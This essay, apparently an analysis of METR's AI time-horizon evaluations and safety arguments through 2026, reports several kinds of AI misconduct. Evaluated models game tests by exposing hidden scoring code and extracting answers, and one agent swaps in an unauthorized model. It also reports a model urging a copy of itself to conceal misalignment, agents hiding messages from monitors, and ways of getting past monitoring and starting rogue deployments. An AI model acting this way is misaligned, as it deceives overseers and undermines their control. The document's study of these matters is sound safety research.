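When an agent cheats on a task, evaluators can't tell from the run whether it could have completed the task honestly. If they score the run as either a success or a failure, they are assuming an answer. Discarding the run avoids that assumption but can also bias the result, because agents may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest.

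Whether cheating was scored as success or failure made little difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The 14 confirmed cases were about 4% of the runs on METR's two main sets of tasks, though scoring them as successes raised the upper end of the interval from about 6 hours to 10. METR's monitor had caught 95% of known cases of cheating by earlier models. Any cheating it missed would count as success and make the measured horizon too long, which would not undermine its use as an upper limit.

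In June 2026, METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score its final answer. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The table compares the two models, but METR measured them on different task collections.

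| Cheating runs count as | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| failures (METR's standard) | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min–5 h 50 min) | 11.3 h (5–40 h) |
| no data | – | 71 h (13–11,400 h) |
| successes | about 3 h 50 min | over 270 h |

Counting cheating as success multiplied the earlier model's horizon by 1.4 and Sol's by at least 24. Discarding Sol's cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which raised the upper end of the interval to 11,400 hours, more than five working years. METR considered none of the three results robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

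METR's standard scoring is sensible for estimating how much honest work an agent can do. It is less suitable for setting an upper limit on dangerous ability, because finding a flaw in a test environment and extracting hidden files is close to what an attacker does. But the 270-hour figure isn't credible as a limit either, because finding the answer to a long project doesn't show that an agent can do the project. The test therefore gives no trustworthy upper limit for Sol under any of the three treatments. Clearer instructions might reduce the problem in future tests, since METR believes that prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat.

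Open cheating is some evidence against sandbagging, because a model that breaks the rules to raise its score is probably not trying to lower it. The model could still underperform on selected tasks. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

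### Measurement by the end of 2026

As of early September, METR had added no horizons to its tracker since Mythos Preview's in May. It listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without one, and warned readers not to treat the tracker as a complete record of the most capable models. The highest horizon on the chart might therefore be low only because METR had not published a result for a stronger model.

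In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with access to the model over ten business days. It chose long, difficult tasks relevant to AI research and called the evaluation preliminary. In late November, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* still listed this as the latest evaluation report.

The larger revision by Kinniment and colleagues followed on 20 November. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially while models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

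Adding longer tasks can let a test measure longer horizons, but an upper limit based on those tasks depends on estimates of how long people would take to complete them. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots that show how well human completion time predicts difficulty, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

### Evidence that horizons are too long

A defender of the horizon argument can reply that measured horizons are mostly too long, because real work is messier than METR's tasks. The writer Ramez Naam makes this case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside AI companies. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's measurements to newer models are 33 times as long as his OpenAI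 figure.

Much of this gap may come from whose working time the task lengths are based on. METR times outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders in its small comparison. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to its own staff, adjusting for this difference would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to roughly 2 to 7. METR's task lengths would still be longer, which is reassuring if its horizons are used as an upper limit.

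Naam also argues that progress on real tasks is much slower than the forecasts. This depends on the success rate. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the two values for each month, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric middle, gives these horizons:

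| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 min | 13 min |
| October 2026 | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

The 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. These estimates are rough because each curve is drawn through only two points, which leaves no data to test it. They still suggest that slow progress at high reliability is little reassurance about operations that need to succeed only once.

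The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. An upper limit has to hold for the kinds of work an operation would need, and these may be the ones agents do best.

### How long does a margin last?

Even an accurate horizon supports the argument only until models improve enough. If horizons double every D days, a horizon H reaches a length L after

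D × log2(L/H) days

METR's 20-hour bound was 7.4 times GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, or 2.9 doublings away. Horizons would take about 260 days to grow that much if they doubled every 89 days, and about 600 days if they doubled every 207. The table shows how errors in the starting horizon would change these estimates.

| Starting horizon | At 89 days per doubling | At 207 days per doubling |
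|---|---|---|
| Main result, 2 h 42 min | 257 days | 598 days |
| Without seven faulty tasks, 3 h 28 min | 225 days | 523 days |
| Cheating counted as success, 3 h 50 min | 212 days | 493 days |
| Both changes, 5 h 15 min | 172 days | 399 days |
| Upper end of the main interval, 5 h 50 min | 158 days | 368 days |
| Composite of the best agent on each task, about 10 h | 89 days | 207 days |
| Upper end with both changes, 17 h 24 min | 18 days | 42 days |

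The composite overstates what any one agent could do, and the last row combines several unfavorable assumptions. But the table shows why a sevenfold margin is smaller than it looks. If the measured horizon is half the true one, the margin runs out one doubling time sooner, however large it is. A company may also use a model internally for two months before release, as METR assumed, and testing takes at least another week or two.

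The doubling time is also uncertain. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes on the newer task collection. Between that model and GPT-5.6 Sol, 219 days later, the horizon of OpenAI's models doubled every 144 days if cheating counts as failure, or every 53 days if METR discards the cheating runs. How METR scores cheating therefore affects both the initial size of a margin and how quickly it shrinks.

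Progress may also accelerate as AI contributes more to research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report of 5 November, based on 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Naam puts the speedup at 1.9 times on the company's internal capability index. If the index converts into horizons at a steady rate, this speedup would shorten a 207-day doubling time to 109 days and a 600-day margin to about 315.

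That estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Naam notes that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with other companies, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to higher spending. The cause matters for predicting whether the pace will continue, but it doesn't change how quickly a margin shrinks at that pace.

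### Did METR's projection hold?

METR's worst-case projection for OpenAI was a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it rounded up to a bound of 20 hours. METR changed its task collection in January, so comparing these figures with later results requires a conversion. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was 46% longer on the new collection, which would raise the worst case to about 19 hours 40 minutes and the bound to about 29 hours. This conversion is imprecise because the effect of the change varied by model. METR (2026) found that it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11%, which would put the worst case at about 21 or 15 hours.

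OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December) and GPT-5.3-Codex (February) each had a horizon of about six and a half hours on the new collection. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview was the first model for which METR reported a horizon above 16 hours, so no OpenAI model METR had measured by April had reached that level. METR's 20-hour bound therefore held for all of those models, whichever conversion is right.

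Anthropic was further ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and AISI was already testing Mythos Preview by April. Mythos Preview's horizon had an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, so it could have been below METR's worst case for OpenAI or well above the 20-hour bound. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15. By early March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

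The projection also covered models that OpenAI might have been developing internally, but whether it held for them is unclear. AISI had results for GPT-5.5 by May 2026, around the end of METR's six-month period. GPT-5.5 did as well as the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's 20-hour network attack, which suggests a similar horizon, though that is only one task. METR had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5, and its tests could not have reliably distinguished 20 hours from 30.

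## What did evaluators rely on once horizons outran the tests?

In June 2026, METR rejected its horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how it scored cheating. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

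This is still an inability argument, but a relative one. In November 2025, METR compared a model with a fixed bound of 20 hours. In June it compared Sol with other models, so its conclusion depends on evidence that those models are too weak to be dangerous. The argument also gets weaker each time evaluators reuse it. If horizons double every four months, models that stay on the trend will have eight times the horizon after a year, and evaluators would have passed each one as no great advance.

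METR had focused on Sol's ability because it considered ability a more important limit than alignment on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It expected alignment to matter more as models improved. Sol's open misbehavior reassured METR somewhat, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies such as systematic power-seeking. But training might teach models to hide those tendencies. METR wrote that checking for this takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide.

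### Means, motive and opportunity

METR had already tried an approach with more access in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models so that it could repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of model releases.

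The main question was whether agents could start a rogue deployment and keep it running. METR divided the evidence into three parts, which METR summarized in its progress report for March to June:

| Part | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could agents take? | Strong engineering, but weak strategic judgment and stealth |
| Motive | Might they attempt such actions? | Frequent deception and overreach on hard tasks, but no known egregious bids for long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
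| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed, given the safeguards? | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but varied in quality and were possible to disable or fool |

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from a nonprofit that covers AI risk, illustrates what "small" means. An agent could take about as much computing power as the employee it worked for could use, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight. David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude. He found enough unwatched computing power for roughly one copy of a leading model. He estimated that Anthropic would catch an agent within days, or at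 most weeks, if it tried anything significant.

The likely motive was to get enough computing power to finish a task, since agents often run out of computing credits first. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model, but its account had no credit left. The agent found a free model online and used that instead, after noting that the scoring program checked only the output.

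A time horizon is evidence about means alone. For small deployments, an argument that the means were missing no longer held in early 2026.

### A limit on skills instead of length

The strongest agents completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 or 20 hours. They could also finish projects that would take experts weeks when progress was easy to check, as in MirrorCode. METR supplemented its benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

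Agents did much worse when they had to outwit someone. They tried to hide messages from AI monitors by writing them in Base64, a standard encoding that the monitors could read just as easily. Some gave incoherent explanations, or drew attention to their sabotage by checking whether it had worked. Rein also compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring. The best internal Anthropic models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

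That test is small. A score of 16 out of 32 has a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 66%, so a model with a modest ability to recognize good strategies could have produced it. Other results are consistent with it, though. When Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, it made nothing in any of four runs. In a separate experiment by Andon Labs, an AI managing a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

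METR's explanation is that agents are strong where they can "hill-climb", or make many small attempts with quick feedback and build on the successes. They are much weaker where this is difficult or risky, such as when hiding from investigators.

Task length therefore doesn't capture much of what separates the two kinds of work. Suppose an agent in hiding has a 20% chance each day of making a mistake that exposes it. Its chance of staying hidden is about 50% after three days and 4% after two weeks, even if it can do a month's worth of programming in that time. That chance depends on how long or how often the agent risks discovery. An agent that works faster than a person would finish the same operation with fewer days of exposure, which a horizon measured in human hours doesn't reflect.

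A limit based on skills is easier to test than one based on task length, because evaluators can check in minutes whether a model recognizes a bad strategy, without using tasks that take people weeks. But it covers fewer operations, because an attack that is over before anyone investigates needs little stealth. The limit could also disappear once developers learn to train better judgment, which they are trying hard to do.

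The limit also depends on how defenders respond. METR's conclusion was about deployments that face an investigation or a serious shutdown attempt, so it assumes the company would carry these out. 80,000 Hours draws the same distinction. Until 2026, one could argue that agents were too unreliable to sustain a rogue deployment even if they wanted to and had an easy opportunity. By May, that argument also depended on companies taking active countermeasures.

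METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring" (quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. It began in an authorized test, so it only partly fits METR's definition of a rogue deployment, but it was far larger than one hidden copy of a model.

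### Measuring the speed of research directly

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate.

One of METR's main objections concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR objected to the report's reasoning too, because it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

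METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report to go on. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including the results of METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Time horizons were probably part of this evidence, since METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* refers readers to them in a footnote. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence, because a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it. None of this evidence could support the decision to release the model, because it appeared only afterward.

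A later review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tried to measure how much research had accelerated. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company. Evaluators could look at whether research had sped up, rather than guess from the length of a model's tasks how much the model might speed it up.

METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's internal capability index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold requires a doubling with a plausible link to AI doing the research. The interval runs from well below two to well above it, so even this direct measure doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9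 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she also notes that Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company had said in August that its models had not reached this point.

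This assessment again used staff surveys, in which users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Taken literally, that exceeds the tenfold speed-up of researchers that METR had used in 2025 to define AI R&D automation. But the figure comes from informal polls and interviews, which METR, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered hard to interpret. The 12-fold and twofold figures don't necessarily conflict. If AI made slightly over half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go twice as fast.

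METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is a drawback of measuring acceleration directly, since the evidence may become clear only after the acceleration has begun. Time horizons were supposed to give warning earlier, while they were still below the required length.

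### Evidence about alignment and safeguards

The inability argument is one of four kinds of safety argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguished in 2024. As it weakened, evaluators and developers turned to two others: that outside controls would prevent a catastrophe, and that the model is trustworthy.

METR's current proposal for assessing the risk of losing control of AI has three parts:

- Alignment: METR would analyze a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment.
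- Control: it would ask whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught.
- AI R&D acceleration: it would estimate how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

A model's ability still matters for control, but only relative to the company's defenses. Saturated tests can't fully explain the change, because METR was already developing ways to measure monitoring in late 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) also announced plans to begin work on alignment safety cases in 2026.

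After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also argued for structured safety documentation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said developers should have to produce this documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

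By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is less certain, and that alignment becomes more important once the model has broader access. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, so the containment has to hold against their best attempts. A model's weakness at planning or stealth would add protection, but the company wouldn't need to know exactly how weak the model was.

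These arguments also have serious gaps. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on them. She thinks it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months, whereas METR had offered a six-month bound in November 2025.

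Outsiders also have to take more on trust. An independent group can measure the horizon of a public model without its developer's help, but it can't inspect a company's incidents or monitoring without permission. In the Frontier Risk Report exercise, METR let companies withdraw silently before approving the use of their information, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. But unlike in some earlier evaluations, the companies had no right to approve the final report.

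METR saw far more of Anthropic's data in its November assessment than in previous reviews, but redactions kept most of the best evidence from readers, so the conclusions were no easier to check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions.

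METR had tentatively planned to repeat the Frontier Risk Report exercise in late 2026, but by late November its list of assessments included no second assessment of the four companies. The only later exercise listed was dated August to October, which matches the study of R&D acceleration at Anthropic. METR's finding that agents could not make rogue deployments highly robust therefore still rested on evidence from February and March.

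### The remaining role of horizons

Horizons still contribute to these judgments as part of the record of progress, which METR fell back on for Sol. A long-term trend can show whether a new model's ability is surprising, but not whether the expected level is safe.

Developers are also considering other measures for setting thresholds. At the end of 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

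Measuring perplexity doesn't require ever longer tasks with human timings. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A time horizon captures those gains because it measures the whole agent at work. It is also easier to connect to a particular danger, since nobody can say what perplexity a model would need to evade an investigation.
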